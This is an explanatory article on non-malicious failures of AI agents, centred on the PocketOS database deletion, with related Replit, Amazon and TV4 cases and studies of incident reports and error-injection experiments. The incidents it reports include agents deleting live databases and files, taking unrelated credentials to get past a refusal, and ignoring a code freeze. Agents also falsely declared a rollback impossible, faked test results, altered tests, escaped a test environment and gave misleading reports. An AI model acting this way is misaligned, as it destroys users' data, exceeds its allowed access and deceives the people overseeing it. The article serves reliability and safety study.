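# Non-malicious failures of AI systems: harmful shutdowns, data destruction and reliability engineering

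## What a non-malicious failure is

A non-malicious failure is damage that an AI system causes without an attacker, an ill-intentioned user or a hidden aim. A coding assistant may delete a folder that its user needed, or a driverless car may stop in the middle of a junction because its software cannot classify an object ahead. Engineers have dealt with comparable failures in aircraft, power stations and ordinary software for decades. AI systems complicate the problem because many of them now choose their own actions and can respond to a routine fault with a harmful one.

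### How an agent acts

Most of the software cases involve an agent, an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools. The model only produces text. A separate program, the harness, passes text to the model, runs the commands the model writes and applies rules about which commands are allowed. A tool call is one such command, for example to list the files in a folder or query a database.

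*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of the available tools. The model then returns either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call. If it requests a call, the harness executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final message, which can take hundreds of tool calls for a single user request.

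When a command fails, the harness adds the error message to the prompt, as it would a successful result, and the model often tries again. The loop handles a retry that reads a different file the same way as one that deletes a file that is blocking the command. Only the model's training and the harness's rules can distinguish the two, and the rules may have gaps. For example, Codex's sandbox restricts which files and network addresses a command can reach, but it covers only Codex's own tool for running commands. Tools that a user connects from outside have to enforce their own limits.

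The calls also make changes while the agent is still working. Bolin points out that the main output of a software agent is often the code it writes or edits on the user's machine, so the agent may have done lasting damage before it sends a reassuring final message. A destructive action is one that deletes, overwrites or disables something of value. It is also irreversible if nobody can undo its effect with the means available, which depends as much on the backups as on the command.

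### From "accident" to "mistake"

Early AI safety researchers called this kind of harm an "accident". *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) used the word for cases where a designer had an objective in mind but the resulting system "produced harmful and unexpected results". The paper sorted accidents by where the design went wrong. A designer might write down the wrong objective, or might have the right one but no practical way to check it often. Even with the right objective, poor training data or a model that was too weak could cause bad behaviour.

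This definition is wide. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might disable its own vision, and Amodei and colleagues count that as an accident even though the robot does what its reward encourages. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the original problems with real cases to look for aspects that existing frameworks do not adequately address. The definition is difficult to apply to agents because it depends on a designer's intention, but one company may train the model, another may build the harness, and a customer may grant the access that makes the damage possible.

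Nine years later, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) used a narrower term, "mistakes". It divides AI risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, which are harms that arise from the interaction of many people, organisations or systems. In a mistake, the system causes harm without knowing that its outputs will do so. In the paper's example, an agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line without knowing that the line needs maintenance, and causes a power cut. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend.

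Shah and colleagues read "knowingly" broadly. They ask whether the reason for the harm was intrinsic, meaning that the system could in principle have predicted it. A factor counts as intrinsic even if the model cannot put it into words, provided that researchers could train a detector to find it in the model's internal activations. An extrinsic reason lies in the system's surroundings. For example, a system makes a mistake if it jokes about death when nobody has told it that the user is at a funeral. The same test reclassifies the robot that disables its vision from an accident to misalignment, because Shah and colleagues treat gaming a flawed objective as one of the two sources of misalignment.

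A deleted database is harder to classify. If the agent had no way to tell that the database was in use, the deletion was a mistake. If its activations carried that information and it deleted the database anyway, the deletion would probably count as misalignment, even without a plan or concealment. Non-malicious failures therefore include both mistakes and misalignment as DeepMind defines them. An investigator who has only a log of commands can rarely tell which of the two occurred.

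Shah and colleagues leave mistakes out of their technical programme. They argue that testing and other standard safety engineering should work about as well against AI mistakes as against human ones. But their judgement concerns harm severe enough to damage humanity as a whole, so it offers little reassurance about far smaller harms, such as a company's lost records or a blocked street.

### The border with misuse, attack and hidden aims

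Misuse is the easiest case to separate from non-malicious failure in principle, because a person wants the harm. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) bases its main distinction on whether the operator, the person or firm that deploys the agent, sought the harm. It calls harm the operator did not seek unintentional and traces it to three sources. The agent may misread its goal, something in the environment may redirect the agent, or the operator may configure it badly, as with a price-monitoring agent that sends millions of queries an hour to another company's service.

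That last source includes prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read. Chocron and colleagues classify it as unintentional harm because the operator is innocent, though they accept that the outside attacker is the proximate cause. *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, in which an "accidental meltdown" is unsafe or harmful behaviour in response to an ordinary error, such as a missing file, without any adversarial input. The stricter definition suits the study of prevention better, because ordinary errors don't adapt to defences as attackers do. Many defences still work against both. For example, a harness that blocks the deletion of live data will do so whether an error or an attacker prompted the command.

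A non-malicious failure can look enough like misuse to be treated as misuse. While Jha and colleagues were setting up their experiments, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got a simulated "page not found" error when it tried to open a text file on a researcher's website. It wrote a script to guess other addresses on the site, found the researcher's account on the code-hosting service GitHub, and read every text file there. One file contained a well-known safety benchmark that included requests for help with making a bioweapon. OpenAI flagged and blocked the account running the agent, and the matter eventually reached the university's administration and campus security, although nobody had meant any harm.

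The reverse confusion is also possible. In 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Chocron and colleagues list the incident under unintentional harm. The operator had not sought the intrusion, but for Hugging Face it was effectively an attack.

Hidden aims pose the most difficult question of the three. A model that secretly pursued a goal of its own might be expected to err in the same direction again and again. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how far errors have such a direction. They generally ran each model at least 30 times on the same question and split its error into two parts:

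error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far a model's average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much its results scatter around that average. The share of the error that comes from variance is called "error-incoherence". It ranges from 0, when the model errs in the same way every time, to 1, when its errors have no common direction. Across science questions, programming tasks and safety questionnaires, error-incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones their incoherence stayed level or rose. Hägele and colleagues conclude that some future failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

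This is useful evidence about how errors behave, but it cannot establish motive. Suppose an agent does damage in a fraction p of identical runs, with damaging runs scored as 1 and clean runs as 0. The mean squared error is p, the squared bias is p², the variance is p(1 − p), and the error-incoherence is 1 − p. An agent that does damage in one run out of ten therefore has an error-incoherence of 0.9, whether it is a schemer that rarely acts or is just clumsy. An agent that always deletes whatever blocks it has an error-incoherence of 0, even if it has no hidden aim.

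### Three kinds of harmful response

An agent may destroy something because it stands in the way of the task. Amodei and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase in its path. If only moving the box earns reward, the robot will probably knock the vase over. An objective that covers only one part of the environment gives the agent no reason to protect the rest, and no designer can list in advance everything that might be damaged. An agent deleted the database of the company PocketOS in much the same way.

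A system can also do harm by stopping while others depend on it. A protective stop is a halt or disconnection that a system makes because it detects a fault or is uncertain. It is meant to prevent harm but may not do so. Amodei and colleagues encountered this problem when they looked for a passive baseline against which to measure an agent's side effects. Doing nothing does not always work as that baseline, because a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box is not being passive. Robotaxis that stall in traffic raise the same problem across a city.

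Damage may also come from an attempt to protect a secret, an unfinished task or the system itself. Two thought experiments in *Concrete Problems* show how a safety measure can cause such damage. If designers penalise any change from the world's starting state, the agent will resist changes that people make. If they penalise the agent's power to influence its surroundings, it may smash a vase to remove the option of breaking it later.

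The distinction matters in practice because preventing one kind of response can cause another. A rule to stop when in doubt is sensible for an agent with write access to a database but may be dangerous for a vehicle on a railway crossing.

### Reliability, availability and safety

Engineers judge these systems by several standards that are easy to confuse. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues list reliability, availability and safety as separate attributes of dependability.

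Reliability is a system's ability to perform its intended function without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Engineers often write it as R(t), the probability that no failure occurs before time t. Availability is the share of time during which the system is ready for use. Over the long run, it equals the mean time to failure divided by the sum of the mean time to failure and the mean time to repair. A server that crashes after every hour of running and restarts in one second is available about 99.97% of the time, but it never runs for a whole day without failing. Safety is the absence of unacceptable harm to people, property or surroundings, whether or not the system does its job.

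A system can therefore be reliable and unsafe. An agent that clears disk space every night without fail is reliable, but it is unsafe if it regularly deletes the only copy of somebody's records. An agent that hands half its tasks back to a human because it is unsure may be safe but of little use. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) notes that a correct answer may follow unsafe tool calls, and that an agent that cannot finish a task may still respond safely by abstaining.

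They nevertheless want a wider notion of reliability, in which unauthorised actions, privacy breaches and unsafe tool use count as failures and a well-judged abstention counts as a success. This would remove much of the difference between reliability and safety. But, as in the vase example, somebody would have to specify beforehand which side effects count as failures.

### Fail-safe design and the Boeing 787

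A safe state is one in which a system does acceptably little harm after a failure. Engineers design a fail-safe system to enter a safe state when something fails, often by stopping. A train, for instance, can usually stand still on the track, so its air brakes clamp on when the pressure in the brake pipe drops. Engineers design a fail-operational system to keep working, perhaps at a reduced level. An airliner cannot stop in flight, so its designers fit several generators and count on them not to fail together.

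In a common-cause failure, a single cause disables several parts that the designers counted on to fail separately. If each of four generators had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on a given flight, all four would fail on one flight in a trillion. If a single fault can disable all four, the chance of losing them all is at least the chance of that fault.

The Boeing 787 contained such a fault. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, addressed it in an airworthiness directive, a binding safety order that took effect on 1 May 2015 (Federal Register, 2015). Boeing had found in laboratory testing that a software counter inside each generator control unit would overflow, or run past the largest number it could hold, after 248 days of continuous power, putting the unit into fail-safe mode. (The figure fits a signed 32-bit counter that advances every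 hundredth of a second, which runs out after 2³¹ steps, or about 248.6 days, although the FAA did not describe the counter's design.) If the four main units had started up at the same time, they would all enter that mode together, and the aircraft would lose all AC power regardless of the phase of flight. The FAA warned that the crew could lose control of the aircraft, and it issued the order without waiting for public comment.

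Neither an attacker nor an AI was involved. Fail-safe mode was tolerable for one control unit, but it was safe for the aircraft only while the other three kept running. Having four units protected the aircraft well against random breakdowns, but not at all against an error they all shared, which would affect them all at once.

As a temporary remedy, airlines had to switch off the aircraft's electrical power at least every 120 days, which the FAA estimated would take one hour of labour and cost $85 each time. On 20 November 2018, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) replaced the earlier order and gave operators 12 months to install corrected software in all six of each aircraft's control units, including the four main ones.

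AI agents can share faults in the same way. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model strongly tended to fail together, and they warn against multiplying the reliabilities of such agents as if their failures were independent. So if two agents run on the same model, having one review the other's deletions may be a much weaker safeguard than it appears.

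## How a blocked task becomes a deleted database

In April 2026, a coding agent working on another task deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to handle reservations, payments and customer records. The agent was Cursor, an AI code editor, running Claude Opus 4.6, which had been Anthropic's flagship model until earlier that month. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, described the incident in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the database, gave its account three days later in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Mahmoud Abdelwahab. The two accounts largely agree on the sequence of events but differ on which safeguards were missing.

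### From a login error to a deletion

The agent was doing routine work in a test environment, which developers keep separate from the live system so they can try things safely. It hit a credential mismatch, meaning its login details were not the ones the system expected. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the unit of disk storage on which Railway keeps a database.

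The simplest way for the agent to avoid the deletion was to report the mismatch and wait. Crane's project rules prohibited guessing, and Cursor advertised guardrails that could stop commands from destroying live systems, but neither prevented the deletion. The command may have been hard to catch because the agent used curl, a common program for sending requests to web addresses, and put the instruction to delete inside the text of the request. A filter for file-deletion commands would probably miss that instruction, but a harness that required a person to approve every request to the hosting provider would catch it.

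The agent also needed authority that its task did not give it. It searched for an API token, a string of characters that a program sends to a service to prove it is authorized, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token also allowed its holder to delete live volumes. If PocketOS had kept the token out of the agent's reach, or if the token had covered only domains, the agent could not have used it to delete the volume.

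Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether a narrower token was available. Crane wrote that nobody could restrict Railway's tokens and that every one was "effectively root", with an administrator's full powers. Abdelwahab replied that Railway offered tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, and that PocketOS's token had the widest scope. A token limited to the test environment would have stopped this deletion, so Crane overstated the case. But Abdelwahab listed no token limited to a type of operation, such as managing domains, except in a system meant for third-party apps. He also conceded that Railway's set-up process had made the broadest token the easiest to create.

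The agent then sent the request without checking which environment the volume belonged to. When Crane later asked why, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. That reply is the only evidence that it guessed, because a log records only commands. The agent could have safely looked up the volume first. Separate accounts for test and live systems would have been safer still, because a token from the test account could not have reached the live database, whatever the agent assumed.

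Railway's API deleted the volume immediately. If someone had deleted it through Railway's dashboard, the owner would have had 48 hours to cancel. Eleven days earlier, on 13 April, a customer reported on Railway's help forum that they had used the same API call to delete the wrong one of two volumes and had lost live data (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). A Railway employee replied that the API skipped the 48-hour safeguard and deleted permanently. If Railway had extended the delay to the API then, Crane could have cancelled the PocketOS deletion.

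According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds, which is hardly enough time for a person watching the screen to read the command, understand it and intervene. Only a barrier already in place or a way to undo the deletion could have helped.

The call also appeared to destroy the backups, because Railway stored a volume's backups on the same volume. Railway's documentation mentioned that wiping a volume deletes its backups, but Crane had not taken this into account. A recent copy with another provider, under a different login, would have limited the loss to the data added since that copy. As with the Boeing 787's generator control units, the owner had assumed that several things would fail separately, but one cause could disable them all. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) traces the defect to the credential, which could reach both the database and its backups.

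### The outage and the recovery

The deletion took place on Friday 24 April 2026. Crane, posting on Saturday 25 April, wrote that it happened the previous afternoon and referred to 23 April as the day before the incident. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* also date it to 24 April. Leib's ABC News report, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (2026), implies that it happened on Saturday, probably because Leib mistook the date of the post for the date of the deletion.

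On Saturday morning, renters arrived to collect cars from firms that no longer had records of who they were. PocketOS restored its most recent usable backup, which was three months old, and Crane spent the day helping clients reconstruct later bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Clients who had signed up during those three months were missing from the restored database, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them.

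According to the best-supported account, PocketOS lost its data for about two days and then got it back. Crane announced on Sunday 26 April that Railway had recovered the data, and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told Leib that his team had restored it within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane. Abdelwahab wrote that the customer had "all their data" again, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) described the restoration as apparently complete. Some later accounts still describe the loss as permanent. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, reported on 4 May that PocketOS had ultimately had to recover from the old backup, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* states that nobody could recover the backups.

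Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site for events such as a data-centre failure. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) attributes the recovery to the provider's own backups. Abdelwahab added that the API call had made the customer's backups look unavailable in Railway's interface, so they too may have survived. PocketOS could not reverse the deletion with the means it had, but Railway was able to.

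Much of the delay was organisational. A Railway spokesperson told Chandler that a support engineer had thought someone else was already working on the ticket. A clear procedure for urgent data loss might have cut the outage from two days to a few hours.

Railway could not recover from every deletion the way it did for PocketOS. In a later forum thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had erased data inside a live database asked for the same help. An employee replied that the cases were very different because Railway's safeguards covered the deletion of a whole volume. An agent that emptied the tables through an ordinary database login might therefore have done more lasting harm than the one that deleted PocketOS's whole volume. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API and has also delayed the deletion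 of backups.

### Replit and Amazon

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from Replit, a coding platform. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the system, but the agent deleted the live database anyway. It told him that a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier saved state, was impossible. As Vanlightly recounts in *Remediation*, Lemkin tried one regardless and got the data back.

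The freeze was only an instruction, so the agent could still change the database. Revoking its write access during the freeze would have prevented the deletion. The agent's false statement about the rollback could have done more damage than the deletion if Lemkin had believed it.

The Amazon case is harder to reconstruct because the company disputes the press reports. It concerns Kiro, an AI coding tool that Amazon uses and sells. According to a Financial Times story summarised in PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI*, engineers let Kiro resolve an issue without intervention, and the tool chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption took place in December 2025 and lasted 13 hours, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. The Financial Times relied on four sources and reported that AI tools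 had caused at least two outages.

Amazon replied on its website that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the problem was a misconfigured role, a set of permissions that a person or program takes on, and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. According to Amazon, the interruption affected one service, Cost Explorer, in one of its 39 geographic regions. Customers use Cost Explorer to track their cloud spending, and Amazon said none had contacted it about the interruption. It called the claim of a second event "entirely false". Amazon now requires a colleague's review before anyone gets access to live systems.

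In this reply, Amazon did not deny that Kiro had deleted the environment or dispute the figure of 13 hours, although it called the interruption brief. Both accounts of the December event may therefore be correct. The role may have given Kiro too much power, and Kiro may have used it badly. Engineers often delete and rebuild cloud environments on purpose, which is sensible when nobody depends on them. A narrower role, or an engineer reading the plan before Kiro carried it out, might have prevented the deletion at Amazon.

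Reports of such losses continued in late 2026. In October, sources told the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet that an AI agent had erased the finished edit of a season of *The Challenge Sverige*. The broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor" instead of AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. The backup failed, and Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* reports that the season was delayed from 22 November to some time in 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that in November the law professor William Baude described how Claude, asked to renumber pages, had deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes. Baude recovered them through Dropbox.

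### Model error, excessive permissions or poor backups

There is good evidence that the model was partly to blame at PocketOS, because Anthropic had already seen related behaviour in Claude Opus 4.6. The system card published with the model in February 2026 reported an increase in "overly agentic behavior" when the model operated a computer, although its overall rate of misaligned behaviour was about as low as its predecessor's. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes the company as also finding "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" during internal use, which is very close to what happened at PocketOS.

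Models also differ in how often they take destructive actions. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a digest of a later Anthropic system card, reports that in one set of coding tests Opus 4.6 behaved destructively about twice as often as the newer Mythos Preview. That difference is hard to reconcile with ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, which argues that the model "didn't fail" and that everything around it did. ServiceNow sells software for controlling agents, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

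Some apparent model errors may be faults in the harness. Crane cites a case from December 2025 in which a Cursor agent deleted files and ended running processes after its user had told it not to run anything. A member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in Plan Mode, which is meant to limit an agent to reading until a person approves its plan. A better model might have obeyed the user, but a working Plan Mode should have blocked the commands even if the model disobeyed.

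The case for blaming excessive permissions is stronger, because narrower permissions would have prevented the PocketOS deletion whatever the model did. The forum post of 13 April supports this, since the customer lost live data through the same API call but reported making the mistake personally and did not mention an agent. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), an analysis of AI-related losses for insurers, gives PocketOS its lowest score for control. The company had written rules, but no technical control kept the agent from reading a powerful token, and the provider stored the backups where one call could delete them along with the live data.

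Even so, restricting an agent's own permissions does not help if a more powerful credential is within its reach. Kaya and colleagues tested this by giving small open models database tasks with restricted permissions and placing an administrator's password in one of the tables. The agents read and used the password in only 24 of 4,032 trials, mostly after the database had refused a command. But one model, Qwen3.5-9B, used it in 20 of the 70 trials in which it saw the password. Most of these agents were trying to make a change their own login did not allow, much as the PocketOS agent was trying to get past a login error. The models were far smaller than Opus 4.6, so the rates may not carry over to commercial agents, but the experiment does show that an agent can look for another way in after a refusal.

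Poor backups made the damage permanent, but they didn't cause it. To test the effect of backups separately, Kaya and colleagues ran a fixed list of mistakes from a script, with no AI model involved. On the PostgreSQL database, 17 of 21 mistakes permanently destroyed protected data without a backup, and none did with the minimum backup described in PostgreSQL's documentation. The researchers made the backup immediately before each mistake, which is the most favourable case. A company whose last good backup is three months old would do much worse.

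In the similar DataTalks.Club case of February 2026, a Claude Code agent working for the developer Alexey Grigorev destroyed the live database of an online course platform, along with its automatic snapshots. Amazon's support staff restored the database a day later from an internal snapshot. Kaya and colleagues point out that here, as at Replit and PocketOS, instructions did not stop the agent, and the data survived in a layer the agent could not reach. Chandler adds that Grigorev responded with more backups, daily restore tests and protection against deletion, but did not change the agent itself.

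All three explanations therefore hold for PocketOS, each for a different part of the failure. The model's behaviour explains why the command was sent, the token and the API explain why it succeeded, and the backups explain why a weekend's trading suffered. For a company deciding what to fix first, permissions and delayed deletion are higher priorities than the choice of model, because a better model only makes a bad command less likely, while a token that cannot delete live data makes that command fail every time.

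This does not settle who deserves the blame, and most of those who have commented have a stake in the answer. Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, but PocketOS had stored the token in a readable file and had no recent backup outside Railway. Cooper described a "rogue customer AI" with full permissions, but Railway's API had lacked the delay that its dashboard offered. Amazon is right that any tool with the same permissions could have caused the same interruption, but that does not explain why this tool deleted a working environment. GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools* presents the dispute as being about who or what is responsible, but an investigator can establish that several safeguards failed without first choosing a single culprit.

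### The agent's "confession"

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. The agent replied that it had guessed when it should have checked, had run a destructive command nobody had requested, and had violated every principle it had been given. Crane presented this as the agent admitting its failures "on the record, in writing", and the reply became the best-known part of the story.

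In its reply, the agent quoted a rule against destructive commands in git, a program developers use to track versions of their code. Deleting a Railway volume is not a git command, but the agent extended the rule to cover it, arguing that the deletion was far worse than anything the rule mentions. ServiceNow, whose interviewer saw the project's rules file, describes a broader ban on destructive commands that the user hasn't requested. So the agent did break its instructions, but its reply doesn't reliably show which ones.

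A language model generates an explanation as it does any other text, by producing a likely continuation of the text so far. By the time Crane asked what went wrong, the conversation would normally have contained the rules, the command and its result. An apology listing the broken rules would then be a likely continuation, whatever had led to the command. ServiceNow's interviewer asked Crane whether the confession came from the original session or a fresh one. A model in a fresh session could only have interpreted the original session's log, as an outside reader might.

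People do something similar. In a 1977 study by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, healthy people gave plausible reasons for their choices that did not match what had influenced them. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) cites this study and suggests that language models may do the equivalent when asked to explain themselves.

Experiments with models support this suspicion. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) asked three models to explain 20 demonstrably wrong actions. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified 16, and Gemini justified 19, often by presenting the error as a cautious way to save money. The models are older and the samples are small, but they usually gave the justification that the prompt invited, so a prompt that implies guilt could plausibly draw out a confession just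 as easily.

Fluent self-criticism is also weak evidence of good judgement. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), researchers asked six leading models to identify a teenager's writing, then revealed the right answer and asked the models to explain their reasoning. DeepSeek V4 produced the most self-critical explanations, and 68 of its 114 used some form of the word "stereotype". But when the models judged each case independently and without identifying clues, DeepSeek V4 had the lowest accuracy and the highest stated confidence of the six.

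The confession suggests that the model had received the rules, since it could quote them, but it does not show what part they played when the agent sent the command. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used probes to estimate what information models held internally as they moved through simple grid worlds described in text. The models often represented the relevant facts more reliably than they acted on them. An agent that writes "I didn't verify" may therefore have had the information and failed to use it, so we cannot tell from the confession whether the deletion was a mistake or misalignment in Google DeepMind's terms.

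An agent's account of the damage is easier to check than its account of the cause. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a September 2026 case in which a Claude Code agent deleted about 48,000 live files by following folder links out of a test copy, then promptly and correctly warned the developer. But Replit's agent was wrong about the rollback. Kaya and colleagues measured damage by comparing each database before and after a trial, and never counted the agent's report as evidence. Agents gave no usable report in at least a fifth of the damaging trials, usually because they hit the limit on turns first. At least 4% of the reports they did give omitted or denied the change.

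## What incident studies and experiments show

Cases such as PocketOS and Replit show how a failure unfolds, but they are too few to show which failures are common. To find patterns, researchers have sorted large numbers of public reports and run agents thousands of times under controlled conditions. The reports describe real damage, but they cannot give failure rates because nobody knows how many sessions passed without incident. Rates from the experiments apply only to conditions the researchers chose, often because they expected those conditions to cause failures.

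### 290 reports of damaged and leaked files

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 of coding agents misusing files on a user's computer. Of these, 205 are GitHub issues, and the rest come from social media, product forums, blogs and the US National Vulnerability Database, a public list of security flaws. The researchers removed duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and then reviewed its output.

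They sorted the reports into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 exploits (demonstrated ways to attack an agent), and 83 weaknesses (flaws with no demonstrated impact). Their impact figures cover the 207 incidents and exploits, excluding cases where the relevant fact is unknown. Almost a quarter of those 207 are demonstrated attacks rather than accidents, which probably raises the share of leaks in particular.

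Overwriting was the most common kind of damage, at 44%, followed by deletion at 39% and leaked secrets at 17%. Agents replaced source code with placeholders, emptied files or overwrote real data with generated data. An overwritten file keeps its name and location, so the loss may be harder to spot than a deletion. In 42% of cases the harm reached beyond the project, to system files, personal files or secrets. While installing an add-on, one agent corrupted a settings file and then deleted it, along with all the server configurations and login tokens it contained. The project's version history can't be used to restore a file like that.

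Among cases where the report made the agent's reaction clear, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68%. In 21% it recognised the harm and apologised. In the other 11% it made false statements, such as fake test results or invented recovery steps. Zhong and colleagues call these lies, although a report of what an agent wrote cannot show an intent to deceive. Most users (83%) noticed the damage immediately, but this figure is probably too high, because unnoticed damage is seldom reported.

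Of the cases with a known outcome, 40% were unrecoverable (23% with total data loss and 17% with partial loss), 31% were easy to reverse, for example through version control, and 29% took the user substantial effort to reverse. Reporting habits probably inflate the unrecoverable share, since a developer who restores a file in a minute has little reason to write about it. The unrecoverable share also includes leaks, which backups can't reverse.

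The model's own errors contributed to the failure in 168 of the 290 reports, and faults in the harness contributed in 218. A report can have several causes. The most common model error was pursuing the wrong goal (76 reports). Some agents deleted files they were supposed to archive or rename, and others changed a test so that faulty code would pass. In 50 reports, the model went beyond the scope of its task. One user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, but it deleted all of the project's code.

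In 27 reports, the model interpreted the task correctly but misused a tool. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" without quoting or escaping the character, so the command line treated it as the user's home directory and the agent deleted that instead.

Models also failed to follow explicit instructions in 56 reports. In 38 of them, the model ignored an instruction, and one agent later wrote that it tends to "skip the step of checking the rules". In 28, the instruction had dropped out of the context, the text the model receives at each step. When a session grows too long, the harness compresses the older parts, and a rule the user gave at the start may be lost. A model that follows instructions more reliably would not solve this problem, because the rule is no longer in its input.

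These counts don't give failure rates, because public reports include only some of the damaging sessions and don't show how many sessions there were in total. Claude Code appears in 97 of the reports and Cursor in 37, but this doesn't show that Claude Code is more dangerous. If people had run Claude Code 100 million times and Cursor one million times, there would be about one report per million sessions for Claude Code and 37 per million for Cursor. A product will also look worse if its users usually report problems publicly on GitHub instead of emailing the company.

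Two other catalogues distinguish more clearly between accidents and demonstrations. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) has 487 records and separates realised harm from demonstrated capability. It lists the Replit deletion as realised harm, but lists a 2025 exploit in which a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data as demonstrated capability, because nobody documented harm to a customer.

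*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) covers 199 incidents, of which 72 caused harm in the wild and 89 were attacks that researchers demonstrated on real products. Of the 89 demonstrations, 88 involved an adversary, but the harm in the wild came mostly from the agents' own decisions. Common failures included going beyond the scope of a task and acting on the wrong environment, file or recipient. Successful attackers may go undetected, so attacks could account for a larger share of the actual harm than of the recorded harm.

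### Ordinary errors under controlled conditions

Experiments can measure how often failures occur because the researchers know how many runs they started. Jha and colleagues gave agents simple, harmless tasks inside isolated software containers and introduced an error into each. They used seven errors, four on the local machine and three on the web. The table shows how often each error led to at least one behaviour of medium or high severity in the main experiment of 1,920 runs.

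| Simulated error | What the user had asked for | Runs with unsafe behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Website refuses further requests (rate limit) | Analyse an online file | 91.7% |
| File needs administrator rights | Report one value from it | 89.4% |
| File does not exist | Summarise it | 80.6% |
| Permission denied | Summarise a file | 80.0% |
| Web page not found | Analyse an online file | 69.5% |
| Web page arrives incomplete | Report details from it | 14.4% |
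| Script needs software that is not installed | Run the script | 10.6% |

The main experiment combined four harnesses (Codex, Magentic-One, HAL Generalist Agent and Claw Code) with eight models. Six came from OpenAI, ranging from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, and the others were Google's Gemini 3 Flash and xAI's Grok 4.20. GPT-5, the main model, ran in all four harnesses. A pilot of 80 runs tested Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code on four of the seven errors. Across all 2,000 runs, 1,297 (about 65%) contained at least one medium- or high-severity behaviour, as did 53 of the 80 Claude pilot runs (about 66%).

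The researchers also ran the same tasks without the errors. In 406 successful error-free runs, they found three unsafe behaviours, one of medium severity and none of high severity. That is 0.41 harmful steps per 1,000, compared with 66.8 per 1,000 in the runs with errors, so the tasks themselves did not cause the difference. The comparison excludes error-free runs in which the agent failed for another reason. This may exaggerate the difference a little, but hardly enough to explain a gap of more than 160 times.

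Jha and colleagues group the behaviours into five categories:

- scope overreach, in which the agent searches or reads things unrelated to its task
- subversion of security boundaries
- unauthorised access to private information, or disclosure of it
- unauthorised contact with other people
- misleading reports to the user

With GPT-5, scope overreach was the largest category (341 of 1,108 recorded behaviours), followed by boundary subversion (314). There was no separate category for deletion. The tasks only required the agents to read something or run a script, so deleting a file would rarely have helped. The experiment therefore supports part of the explanation for PocketOS, that an agent may look for another way to get access after an error, but it does not show how often an agent would go on to delete a database.

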